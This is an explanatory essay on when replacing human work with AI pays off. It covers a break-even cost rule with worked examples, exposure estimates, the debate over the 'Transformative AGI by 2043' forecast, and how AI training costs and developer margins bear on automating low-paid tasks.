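# Is it worth replacing human work with AI? Training cost, return on investment and the limits of automation

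## When is it worth giving a task to a machine?

Automation is the use of machines, including software, to do work that people would otherwise do. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, most of the debate about automation has been about artificial intelligence, especially large language models. These are the programs behind chatbots, and they write documents and code, answer customers and operate other software.

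Employers need to know what an AI system costs as well as what it can do, although public discussion is mostly about its abilities. A shop that pays a person $6 to answer a refund request has no use for a machine that answers it perfectly for $40. Thompson (2026), in *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, argues that firms will give work to AI when it is cheaper than a person, regardless of what a demonstration has shown. Even an AI as capable as a human would take over the world's cheap and occasional work only if it did that work for less than people charge, or did it enough better to justify the higher price.

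### Jobs, tasks and exposure

A job is a bundle of tasks. Someone in customer service answers refund requests, updates records and calms angry callers, and software may be good at one of these and poor at another. Economists therefore study automation task by task, usually with O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. It lists 18,796 tasks, about 18.5 per occupation, according to *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026).

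People often confuse three ideas when they talk about how much of this work AI could take. A task has *exposure* if AI could technically do it or help with it, whatever the cost. Researchers usually use the definition in *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026), which counts a task as exposed if access to AI could cut the time it takes by at least half at equal quality. *Technical feasibility* of automation is a stronger condition, because the machine has to produce an acceptable result itself, not merely speed up the person doing the task. *Economic viability* also requires the AI's full cost for each accepted piece of work to be lower than the cost of a person doing it.

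The best-known estimates of how many workers are exposed to AI do not include the cost of using it. The most cited is that 80% of US workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed to language models, and 19% have at least half. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) traces this estimate to a 2023 study that rated tasks against the abilities of GPT-4, and criticises policy analysts for still using the scores as if nothing had changed since. Newer estimates also leave out cost. Mouchel and colleagues put 23% of US workers in highly exposed occupations when they fit their index to records of how people use the Claude chatbot, and 30% when they do not. The result changes more depending on how they count tasks that AI could speed up only with extra software or deeper integration into a firm's systems. In the fitted index, giving those tasks no credit leaves 8.6 million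 highly exposed workers, while giving them full credit raises the figure to 45 million, without accounting for what somebody would have to pay for that software.

Actual use of AI lags well behind its potential. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported in March 2026 that language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, while its measure of automated, work-related use covered 33%. Authorising drug refills, for example, was rated as fully exposed to AI but had no observed use. The company attributes the gap partly to legal limits, missing software, the need for human checking and weaknesses in the models, so the gap does not measure cost alone. It is also somewhat overstated, because Claude's records exclude people who do these tasks with a rival's product.

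### The break-even rule

A simple inequality covers most of what follows. The machine is the cheaper choice when

**F/N + (c + r)/p < w × h**

where

- F is the fixed cost, the money a firm spends once however much work follows (engineering, installation, training);
- N is the number of accepted pieces of work over the system's life;
- c is the running cost of one attempt, mainly computing;
- r is the cost of having a person review that attempt;
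- p is the acceptance rate, the share of attempts good enough to use;
- w is the fully loaded wage per hour, meaning pay plus taxes, benefits and other costs of employment;
- h is the number of hours a person needs for one piece.

The cost of human labor is easy to underestimate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026) reports that private-sector workers in the United States cost their employers an average of $46.89 an hour in June 2026, and wages made up only 70% of that. Part-time workers cost an average of $25.20 an hour, and those in leisure and hospitality cost $17.21.

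People often forget the division by p on the left side. If a firm accepts half of the AI's attempts, it needs two attempts on average for each usable result, and it pays for computing and review each time.

*GDPval*, OpenAI's test of its own and other companies' models on professional work, shows how much review and failed attempts add to the cost of using a model. For a set of 220 tasks, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) estimated that a human expert cost $361 per task and that reviewing a model's attempt cost $86. Based on computing costs alone, GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than the expert, but graders preferred its work to the human's only 39% of the time. When only those wins counted as acceptable and the cost of review and repeated tries was included, GPT-5 was 1.63 times cheaper. The older GPT-4o was 5,172 times cheaper than the expert on computing costs alone, but nearly twice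 as expensive once the other costs were included.

The 39% figure is a harsh measure, since other experts who re-examined GPT-5's losing entries most often judged them "acceptable but subpar". Models have also improved a good deal since 2025, but a better model does not remove the cost of review. At $86 a review, even a model that passed every time would cost about a quarter of the $361 charged for the expert. Banks seem to face similarly high review costs. EconoTimes' *McKinsey Estimates Human Review Makes Up Most Variable Costs* reports an estimate that human oversight makes up 70% to 75% of the variable cost of one customer-service task, against 20% to 25% for the AI's computing.

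### A worked example

A task that takes a person 15 minutes costs $6 at a fully loaded wage of $24 an hour. If an AI attempt costs $0.50 to run and $0.80 to review (two minutes of the same worker's time), and the firm accepts 80% of attempts, each usable result costs $1.30 / 0.8, or about $1.63. The firm saves about $4.38 on each one.

Setting the system up has a fixed cost of $50,000. Dividing that by the saving per piece gives the break-even volume, roughly 11,400 pieces. The payback time is how long the firm takes to process that many pieces, which is the fixed cost divided by the yearly saving. Return on investment is the total saving over a chosen period minus the fixed cost, as a percentage of the fixed cost.

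| Wage per hour | Pieces a year | Person, per piece | AI, per accepted piece | Payback on $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $24 | 100,000 | $6.00 | $1.63 | 6 weeks |
| $24 | 10,000 | $6.00 | $1.63 | 14 months |
| $24 | 1,000 | $6.00 | $1.63 | 11 years |
| $12 | 100,000 | $3.00 | $1.13 | 14 weeks |
| $3 | any number | $0.75 | $0.75 | never |

The same AI does the work equally well at both firms. The firm with 100,000 pieces a year saves $437,500 in its first year, a return of 775%. The firm with 1,000 pieces a year saves about $21,900 over five years, so it loses more than half of its investment.

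In the bottom row, the reviewer's wage has fallen along with everyone else's, so two minutes of checking costs $0.10. That brings the cost to $0.60 per attempt, or $0.75 per accepted piece, the same as the person costs. Since each piece saves nothing, no volume recovers the $50,000.

The table does not reflect that retrying works only if a new attempt has a fair chance of passing. If the AI fails on the same awkward cases every time, the firm will give those to a person after one try, and the average cost becomes $0.50 + $0.80 + 20% of $6, or $2.50. The AI still costs less per piece than a person, but break-even rises to about 14,300 pieces.

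Errors that the reviewer misses can add a large cost. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) includes a risk charge on both sides of the comparison. The charge covers unreliability, legal compliance and reputation for the AI, and mistakes, absence and turnover for the human. Suppose one accepted piece in a thousand contains a mistake that costs $2,000 to fix. That adds an average of $2 to the cost of each piece, more than the computing and review together. If people make the same mistake equally often, the charge cancels out.

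A firm can also hand over only part of a task, in which case h should count only the minutes the AI saves the worker. Li and colleagues expect this to be the cheapest arrangement for many tasks, because going from good to near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more than reaching good accuracy. Their model, like the rule here, leaves out the value of any improvement over a person's work. Where a faster or more accurate result is worth money, the rule underestimates the benefit of using AI.

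### What "low-return" can mean

People who doubt that AI will ever be profitable for low-return work may mean tasks that are rarely done, tasks done by low-paid workers, or tasks whose results are worth little. Automating any of these tasks would gain little, but the obstacles differ, and so do the changes that would remove them.

The firm with 1,000 pieces a year has too little volume. Before set-up costs, it would save as much on each piece as the big firm does, but over five years its set-up cost per piece (F/N) is $10, on a task that a person does for $6. Cheaper computing would barely help, since even free computing and free review could save no more than $6,000 a year. A cheaper set-up would help a lot, and so would sharing one. A supplier that sold the same system to a hundred such firms could spread the cost over 100,000 pieces a year, provided that it did not have to rebuild the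 system for each customer. The volume at which machine and person cost the same is the minimum viable scale. For computer vision, it is high enough that Svanberg et al. (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, found automation worthwhile for tasks that make up only 23% of exposed pay.

When the worker is cheap, the obstacle is the machine's cost per accepted result, (c + r)/p, and volume is irrelevant. A call centre with ten million requests a year gains nothing from a machine that costs as much per request as its staff. Cheaper computing, quicker review or a better acceptance rate would change the answer. Gartner (2026), a business research company, predicts that the cost of resolving a customer query with generative AI will pass $3 by 2030, which is more than many offshore agents cost. It expects queries to become more complex and AI suppliers to stop subsidising their prices. The forecast is for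 prices several years away and goes against the usual expectation that computing gets cheaper, but it shows that the bottom row of the table is not an absurd case.

Some tasks produce results that are worth little to anybody. Suppose a shop would pay up to $2 for a summary of each customer complaint. It would never pay a person $6 to write one, so the machine's cost should be compared with $2 rather than $6. At $1.63 per summary, the machine is just worth using.

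The shop can do better still by skipping the review. An unchecked attempt costs $0.50 and is right 80% of the time, so on average it yields $1.60 of value and a profit of $1.10, compared with $0.37 with checking. *UpBench* (2025), a benchmark of AI agents on real labour-market tasks, generalises this calculation. It assigns low-value tasks to AI alone, middle-value tasks to AI with human help, and the most valuable tasks to people, because the cost of failure grows with the value of success. In the shop's case, checking becomes worthwhile once a summary is worth more than about $5.63. These calculations assume that a wrong summary is useless but harmless. If a wrong summary could lead to a lawsuit, the shop should check the summaries or do without them.

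A result of little value can be a reason to use AI, while having few items to process or low wages for the people doing the work is a reason against it. Nobody was doing this low-value work, so automating it displaces no one.

### Human-level at what price?

The same distinction between ability and cost runs through definitions of human-level AI, loosely an AI that can do nearly all the work people do. Katja Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, pointed out that people use the term for two different machines. One replicates human cognitive behaviour at any cost, and the other does it at the price of a human. Grace thought that the any-cost machine could plausibly arrive years before the human-priced one, and should be much less exciting economically, yet people often imagined the two arriving together for want of separate words. (The "at least" in the title is there because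 a machine with every human skill would be far beyond human in some of them, as computers already are in arithmetic.)

AI Impacts (2014) asks whether an AI that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year should count as human-level, and answers that it depends on the purpose. For someone worried that such a system might seize resources or cause destruction, the relevant definition is human-level AI at any cost, since one dangerous machine may be enough. For questions about jobs and economic growth, the relevant definition is AI that can match humans at a human cost.

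Surveys of AI researchers have mostly included cost in their definitions of advanced AI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) defined high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines doing every task "better and more cheaply than human workers", because the social consequences would be profound if machines did all tasks more cost-effectively. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) kept the definition, and the combined forecast from 2023 gave a 50% chance of reaching it by 2047. The questionnaire in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) required only that a machine carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and did not mention price.

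The definition of human-level AI can determine whether such AI could be too expensive for low-return work. If the definition requires AI to do every task more cheaply than people, a system that is too expensive for low-return tasks does not yet qualify. If the definition doesn't mention cost, the question remains open.

For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel in spring 2026 about artificial general intelligence. It defined this as a commercial system that outperforms a top-tenth professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at a computing cost of no more than five times that of the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100 and, if so, expected it by 2050. A system at the top of that price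 range would meet the definition but still fail the break-even rule wherever a competent person was available at the going wage, unless its speed or quality was worth the extra money.

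## What is the argument that human-level AI would be too expensive for low-return work?

People who expect cheap work to stay in human hands, even once a machine could do it, tend to reason like this:

1. Human-level AI is expensive to create. How much this matters depends on the total bill for research and training, and on how many hours of work the owner can spread it over.
2. It is expensive to run. The quantity to measure is the computing cost of an hour's worth of human work, counting only output that someone can use.
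3. Physical work also needs a body. Its hourly cost is the price of the robot divided by the productive hours it lasts, plus upkeep.
4. Investors pay for these things only if they expect a return, so the return they demand and the time they are willing to wait both matter.
5. Automating a low-return task saves little. The saving is the fully loaded wage, times the hours a person needs for one piece, times the number of pieces.
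6. So nobody pays to automate such tasks, and full automation comes late or never. Which of the two it is depends on how fast the machine's costs fall compared with wages.

Anyone can check the first five claims against data. The conclusion follows only if every low-return task has to cover all the costs listed above, including the cost of creating the AI. This assumption is the weakest part of the argument.

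### An early version

In *Modeling Progress in AI*, a paper on better ways to forecast the technology, Brundage (2015) pointed out that a system able in principle to match people in any field might still matter little to the economy if experts had to spend a lot of time adapting it to each new field. Brundage therefore proposed counting human effort when measuring progress, because a result that a non-expert can get from a system represents more progress than the same result after a graduate student's work.

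In the break-even rule, this adaptation work is part of the fixed cost F. Unlike the cost of training the AI, it recurs with each new field, so a firm that pays $50,000 to fit a system to one job may have to pay again for the next. This is a real obstacle for low-volume tasks. In 2015 an AI system usually needed its own training data for each job. Today's language models take instructions in plain English, which removes some of the adaptation work, but firms still have to connect them to their own records and equipment.

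Brundage also suggested that the cost of robot hardware, such as sensors and moving parts, could make the effects of AI vary from place to place, because wages vary. A robot that costs $10 an hour can undercut a worker who costs $17 but not one who costs $3, however good its software is.

Workers also often provide several services at once, like a waiter who carries the food and chats to the customer, so a machine that does only one of them may not save the employer much. And a company that fears lawsuits may turn down a system that beats people in almost every case but fails catastrophically in the rest. Brundage offered all of this as a list of things that a good model should include, without giving numbers or predicting that automation would be unprofitable.

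### The $25-an-hour estimate

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, ran an essay contest on the future of AI and defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as something like AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated a 0.4% chance of meeting that definition by 2043. They stressed that the definition is demanding, since it excludes both an expensive superhuman AI and a cheap AI with gaps in its abilities.

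They set human cost at $25 an hour, and the AI's share of its training cost had to fit within that figure. About $15 was for computing and $10 for the body. A $200,000 robot costs $10 an hour if it works for 20,000 hours, which is ten years of ordinary working weeks or a little over two years of running nonstop.

This threshold is about half of what the average US private-sector worker now costs per hour, but above the $17.21 an hour for leisure and hospitality workers. An AI that barely met it would still be too expensive for much restaurant and hotel work, and for most work in poor countries.

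Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based their estimate of the computing needed on the human brain. They assumed that each time a synapse (a connection between two nerve cells) passes on a signal, a computer would need 1 million to 10 million operations to do the equivalent. Their total for the whole brain is 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, which implies about 10¹⁴ signals per second.

A rough calculation shows why this made them pessimistic. Suppose a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second rents for $2 an hour, roughly the 2023 price. Matching the low end of their range would take 100,000 of these chips, at $200,000 an hour. To reach $15 an hour, costs would have to fall about 13,000-fold, or about 130,000-fold from the high end. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders therefore considered a gain of around five orders of magnitude from better hardware and software combined, and gave it a 16% chance.

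That was the lowest of ten estimates. They multiplied all ten together, taking each one on the assumption that the earlier steps had already succeeded:

| Step, by 2043 | Chance | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms for AGI | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running cost falls below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
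| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not cause too much delay | 70% | 0.74% |
| Trouble caused by AI does not | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% | 0.42% |
| Economic depression does not | 95% | 0.40% |

The probabilities of the three steps about running cost, robots, and chips and power multiply to 4.4%, while those of the remaining steps multiply to about 9%, so most of the pessimism is about cost and physical supply. Their estimate for 2100 was 41%, so this is much more an argument that human-level AI will arrive late than that it will never arrive.

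### Objections to the brain comparison

Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit, wrote the most detailed reply. He posted it in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the paper, where Ted Sanders defended the paper.

Christiano was most sceptical of the brain estimate. Computers already matched people on a range of visual tests. If a biological neuron really did millions of times more useful computing than an artificial one, matching the brain's visual system should have taken millions of times more computing than anyone had ever used. Robot controllers with a few hundred thousand artificial neurons could also walk and grasp about as well as insects, when by the same estimate they should have been worse than a worm. Christiano suspected that the estimate was based on the computing needed to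 simulate a neuron precisely, and doubted that a machine needs to do that to be equally useful.

Sanders denied holding several of the views Christiano criticized, saying the paper did not assume that AI must simulate neurons precisely or that it could not be more efficient than the brain. Sanders said AI was already far better than people at some tasks, and expected the first AGIs to be "expensive and uneven", like early versions of most technologies, and then to improve. Christiano accepted that the paper discusses algorithms more efficient than the brain and gives some weight to a thousandfold improvement, but still thought its range too narrow because plausible estimates of the brain's useful computing differed from the paper's by far more than a factor of a thousand.

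They also argued about the Landauer limit, the least energy a computer must use to erase one bit of information. Christiano calculated that a brain computing as much as the paper claimed would use about 5 watts at that limit. That is nearly half of the brain's actual power, which would make it implausibly close to perfectly efficient. Sanders replied that the paper made no such claim about the brain, and questioned whether each operation has to erase as many bits as Christiano assumed. Neither thought the point decisive.

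Whether the running-cost premise holds depends on this estimate. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, that much computing costs $2 an hour at the chip price above, and the premise fails for nearly every worker in a rich country. If it does 10²⁰, the premise holds for almost everybody. Nobody has measured the right figure, so the cost of existing AI systems for the work they do is much better evidence.

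### Does it make sense to multiply?

Christiano's other main complaint was about the table. If five independent random quantities are each as likely to be above average as below it, the chance that their sum is above average is one half, but the chance that all five are above average is 1/32, or about 3%. Christiano thought the paper made the same kind of mistake as using the second figure in place of the first, because good luck in one place can make up for bad luck in another. For example, better algorithms need fewer chips, cost less to run, and can get useful work out of a worse robot.

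Sanders answered that the paper multiplies conditional probabilities, which is mathematically correct. For example, the 70% for war is the chance that no war delays AGI past 2043, assuming that the earlier steps have gone well. Christiano did not dispute the rule, but objected that a war makes AGI harder without making it impossible, so it should be added up with other factors, including those that would speed up AGI.

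Other readers argued that the steps are not independent, because progress towards AGI would itself speed up the building of chip factories and power stations. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* replies elsewhere that this argument can be circular. If training the first AGI takes between 3×10³⁰ and 3×10³⁵ operations, that AGI cannot help to build the chips needed to train it. (At $2 an hour for the same chip, even the low end would cost about $1.7 trillion.) Only its weaker or more expensive predecessors could help, and the paper's estimates already allowed for their help.

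Sanders has a point here, but he concedes quite a lot with "more expensive predecessors". An AI that costs $1,000 an hour is too expensive for cleaning hotel rooms but could be a bargain for designing chips or writing better training software, and the results would make the next AI cheaper. Christiano thought that automated research would radically shorten the wait for AGI, even if physical tasks turned out to be very hard to learn. Sanders agreed that AI able to do AI research more cheaply than people could be a "huge accelerant". He suggested that their biggest disagreement was about the speed of this self-improvement, and Christiano thought so too. They disagreed about how long AI would stay expensive, and neither claimed it would be cheap from the start.

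The forecast was also far from what other people in the field believed. Researchers surveyed that year for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gave machines a 50% chance of beating people at every task, on cost as well as quality, by 2047. The four extra years cannot explain the difference between 50% and 0.4%. But the survey is not a reliable basis for comparison either. When researchers were asked instead about full automation of every occupation, which sounds like much the same thing, the 50% date moved to 2116.

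### Learning by doing

The 40% for learning speed matters especially for cheap physical work. Reinforcement learning trains an AI by trial and error, rewarding success. Christiano did not expect the speed of learning this way to be a serious obstacle, because a company can run tens of thousands of copies of an AI at once, which should cut the learning time at least tenfold. People also learn to use an unfamiliar machine in a few tens of hours because they carry over skills they already have, and AI could do the same.

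Sanders replied that real-world practice would be the bottleneck, so the extra copies might not help enough. A program can learn the board game Go quickly because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and see at once who has won. Driving is harder to learn because simulations are imperfect and feedback from real roads is slow and expensive. Self-driving cars were learning more slowly than teenagers despite billions in spending. Sanders also struggled to imagine an AI becoming the world's best swimming instructor by practising on thousands of children.

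If Sanders was right, automating each physical job means paying for separate real-world practice. This is the adaptation cost Brundage described, and it would be hard to recover on a rare task. If skills transfer as well as Christiano expected, most of the cost comes from the first few jobs, and later ones are cheap to add.

### Running costs since 2023

The paper's numbers are now out of date, especially its premise about running costs. In OpenAI's *GDPval* test, GPT-5's computing cost about 76 cents per task. At $200,000 an hour, the brain-based figure from the low end of the range, 76 cents would pay for roughly a hundredth of a second. Experts still did better work more often than not, so GPT-5 was not a human-level worker, but it seems unlikely that it needed 100,000 times more computing to become one.

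This does not settle the question for the machine Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had in mind, which has to do nearly everything, including physical work. Hard tasks can use far more computing than easy ones, and a robot has to see and react continuously. Even so, estimates of running costs now rely mostly on evidence from real systems rather than on comparisons with the brain.

Changing that one estimate does not change their forecast much. If the running cost were certain to fall below $25 an hour, the product of the other nine steps would still be only 2.5%. That figure is low mostly because it multiplies so many uncertain steps, so Christiano's objection to the method matters more today than the objection to the brain estimate.

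### Charging the same bill twice

Suppose a company spends $100 billion to develop a human-level AI and expects to sell 50 billion hours of its work. Each hour then has to bring in an average of $2 to cover development, plus $4 to cover the cost of running the AI.

Suppose a clerical task, such as typing up paper delivery notes, uses a million hours a year of labour costing $6 an hour, and automating it saves $2 million a year before development costs. If this task alone had to repay the $100 billion development cost, it would take 50,000 years. Similar reasoning is behind the view that such an expensive machine could never be worth using on such cheap work, though few people would state the argument in this form.

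Charging the task its average share of the $100 billion training cost is also a mistake, because the developer has already spent that money and will not get any of it back by turning the work away. Adding that share, $2 an hour, to the $4 cost of running the AI brings the total to $6, the same as the clerk, so there would seem to be no point in using it. But any price between $4 and $6 leaves both the developer and the customer better off. At $5, each gains $1 million a year. If connecting the AI to the customer's files costs $300,000, the customer recovers that in under four months.

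The developer has to recover its investment, and it can charge more for work that is worth more. If all its likely customers together would not pay enough, investors will refuse to fund the AI and nobody will build it. But investors make that decision before the AI exists, based on the whole market. Once it exists, the price of low-return work only has to cover the extra cost of doing it.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders avoided the crude mistake by counting training as a share of the hourly cost. A single hourly price can still mislead slightly. If an AI costs $25 an hour and $10 of that is a share of training, running it costs only $15, so its owner can profitably rent it out at $16 to a customer who would never pay $25.

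None of this reduces recurring costs. Someone has to buy every additional robot, and an hour it spends folding towels can't be spent on other work. The cost of a low-return task therefore includes the $10 an hour for the robot's body, the computing it uses, and whatever Brundage's experts charge to adapt the system.

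## Does the cost of training an AI count against using it for cheap tasks?

The cost of developing an AI matters much more to the people deciding whether to build it than to a firm deciding whether to give it clerical work, because the firm considers only the price of using it. That price includes part of the development cost, though, and for the lowest-paid work that part can determine whether the AI is worth using.

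### What developers spend

Producing a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time, costs hundreds of millions of dollars in data, computing and skilled staff, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for governments. These costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest training runs will cost over $1 billion by 2027. As of early 2024, the most expensive run that any company had announced was GPT-4's, which used up about $40 million of chips and electricity.

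The amount of computing used in a training run has grown faster than the run's cost. *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of charts from the research group Epoch AI, puts the growth in computing at fivefold a year. Since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. Dividing 5 by 1.49 suggests that cost should grow about 3.4-fold a year, close to the actual 3.5-fold growth.

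The final training run, in which thousands of chips adjust a model's internal numbers for weeks or months, is only part of the bill. Developers first try out ideas on smaller models, and they abandon some runs that go badly. They buy and clean data, and they pay researchers who can command very high salaries. Epoch AI has broken down the spending of three companies, two of them Chinese:

| Company and period | Revenue | Total spending | Computing for research and training | Computing for customers | Staff and other |
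|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.5bn | $9.7bn | $4.1bn | $2.7bn | $2.9bn |
| Minimax, January–September 2025 | $53m | $314m | $142m | $38m | $134m |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $27m | $312m | $183m | $9m | $120m |

Anthropic's figures come from press reports of its own late-2025 projections, so they are less reliable than those for Minimax and Z.ai, which come from documents the two companies had to publish when they sold shares. All three companies spent more on computing for development than on computing for customers.

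Anthropic's $4.1 billion is several times the cost of a single frontier model, so most of it must have gone on other models, experiments and failed runs, though the figures do not show how much went on each. Adding all $2.9 billion of staff and other costs gives an upper limit of $7 billion for development in 2025. The true figure is lower because some of those staff sell the product or keep it running.

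In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year.

### One model, many copies

A trained model is a file of numbers that can be copied at almost no cost, and each copy can do everything the original can. The owner pays for the training once, but still needs chips and electricity to run every copy. By contrast, a firm that trains a worker gets only that worker's hours and has to train the next one from scratch. A workshop that wants to double its output has to buy a second lathe, because each lathe turns one piece of metal at a time.

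In the break-even rule, training is therefore a fixed cost, divided by all the work the AI does for all its customers. In Banerjee and colleagues' model of how firms divide work between people and AI, the training cost per use falls as use grows, while the operating cost per use stays the same. They take the amount of use as given, which probably understates the effect, because a lower price leads customers to use the AI more, and this spreads the training cost further.

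If developing human-level AI cost $1 trillion, about a hundred times everything Anthropic spent in 2025, recovering that over five years would take $200 billion a year. The International Monetary Fund puts world output at roughly $120 trillion a year, and the International Labour Organization estimates that a little over half of the world's income goes to workers, including the self-employed. Workers therefore earn about $60 trillion a year, and $200 billion is about a third of one percent of that.

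Investors would also want a return. If they demanded 15% a year, the yearly payment would rise to about $298 billion. At 30%, it would rise to about $411 billion, still under 0.7% of the wage bill.

An AI will not take over all work at once, and its developer cannot charge customers everything they save. Suppose running the AI costs half as much as the people it replaces, and the developer keeps half of the saving. The developer then earns 25 cents for each dollar of wages replaced. To collect $411 billion a year, it would have to replace about $1.6 trillion of work, or 2.7% of the total. That is a lot of work, but the developer could reach it without using the AI for every cheap task, such as those involving hotel rooms or delivery notes.

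Five years may be too long to allow for earning back the $1 trillion, because developers release new models every few months and customers can leave an old model for a rival's better one. If the money had to be earned back in one year, even without a return, it would equal 1.7% of the world wage bill. Under the 25-cent assumption, the AI would then need to do nearly 7% of the world's work.

The growth rate of training costs is a more serious worry than their level. If the largest run costs $1 billion in 2027 and costs keep rising 3.5-fold a year, a single run will cost $1 trillion by about 2033. Two years later it would cost about $12 trillion, a fifth of the world's wages. Nobody could finance that out of ordinary sales, so the growth has to slow before then unless AI is producing enormous new income. But developers choose how much to spend according to the revenue they expect, so training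 costs are not a fixed obstacle. A smaller market would lead to cheaper models, or to the same models later.

The calculation is very different for an AI that can serve only one small trade. If 5,000 people worldwide earned an average of $40,000 a year writing catalogue entries for stamp auctions, their combined pay would be $200 million a year. An AI that cost $4.1 billion to develop and could do nothing else would need to bring in $820 million a year to pay for itself in five years. Even if it replaced all of these workers and cost nothing to run, it would save only $200 million a year.

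A general model that already reads images and writes prose can also describe stamps, so nobody has to spend $4.1 billion training one for that job. The auction house still has to pay the full cost of adapting the model to its own records. So the training cost is a good argument against building a separate AI for each low-return job. That argument was stronger in 2015, when most AI systems did one job each.

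### Building a model and using one

A new model is worth building if its expected customers together will pay more than it costs to develop and run. Suppose programmers, lawyers and researchers would pay $30 billion more than it costs to serve them, and clerical firms would pay $1 billion more than it costs to serve them. A model that costs $25 billion to develop is worth building with or without the clerical firms, but one that costs $30.5 billion is worth building only with them. As long as the clerical work covers its own running cost, it can only help the case for building the model.

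The clerical firm only has to compare the cost of its clerks with the price of the AI plus the cost of set-up and checking. The developer's past spending on training is a sunk cost, meaning nobody can get it back, so it should not affect decisions about the future.

The cost of training does count when the existing model cannot do the work well enough. If stamp cataloguing needs another $10 million of training, the developer has not spent that money yet, so the auction houses' business would have to be worth at least $10 million to it. Any cheap task that needs its own extra training has the same problem as the stamp-only AI, on a smaller scale.

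Offering one customer a low price can also make it harder to charge another customer more. A developer might be willing to sell an hour of AI work to a typing service for $5 and to a law firm for $100. If the two are buying the same thing, the law firm will ask for the $5 price too. The developer may then keep the price high and lose the typing service, even though serving it would be profitable.

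Developers partly avoid this problem by selling several models, such as a small, cheap one for simple work and a large, expensive one for hard work. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), most of Anthropic's revenue comes from charging customers for the tokens they use, which are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Under this pricing, a short, easy task costs little, and a small firm pays no upfront fee towards training.

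### How much of the price pays for development?

Developers recover their costs by charging more for the model than they spend running it. The Epoch AI breakdown uses a gross margin of 40% for Anthropic in 2025. At that margin, the company spent 60 cents of each dollar of revenue on the computing needed to serve customers, leaving 40 cents for development, staff and everything else.

In the refund example, a task takes a person 15 minutes, an AI attempt costs $0.50 plus two minutes of checking, and the firm accepts 80% of attempts. If 40% of the $0.50 is margin, the computing costs $0.30. The table shows the AI's cost per accepted piece at prices of $0.30, $0.50 and $1.00 per attempt.

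| Wage per hour | Person, per piece | AI at $0.30 an attempt | AI at $0.50 | AI at $1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $24 | $6.00 | $1.38 | $1.63 | $2.25 |
| $12 | $3.00 | $0.88 | $1.13 | $1.75 |
| $3 | $0.75 | $0.50 | $0.75 | $1.38 |

For work paid at $24 an hour, the margin hardly matters, because removing it would add only 25 cents to a saving of more than $4 a task. At $3 an hour, the firm saves 25 cents a task only if the margin is removed. With 100,000 pieces a year, it would then save $25,000 a year and recover its $50,000 set-up cost in two years, while at $0.50 an attempt it would never recover that cost. Training cost can therefore keep AI out of some very low-paid work, through the margin, even though the developer has already spent the money.

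The necessary mark-up depends on the developers' finances, and much better information about those became available in 2026. In October, Anthropic filed the documents a US company needs before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter. It had been $11.6 billion in the previous three months, and only $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025. Operating expenses were $17.5 billion, so the company made an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million the quarter before.

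Anthropic mainly blamed computing bought on short-term contracts, which costs much more than computing under its long-term deals. It also cited $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, without which it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge for the rise in value of the company's convertible notes.

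Anthropic doesn't seem to sell everything below cost. Its spending on computing and infrastructure was less than 60% of its revenue in the quarter and about 55% in the first half of the year, based on figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, and concludes that it has spent very little money.

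Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. That total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in expected computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The company can pay only if its revenue keeps growing quickly. Revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, which is very fast by normal standards but a third of the second quarter's rate.

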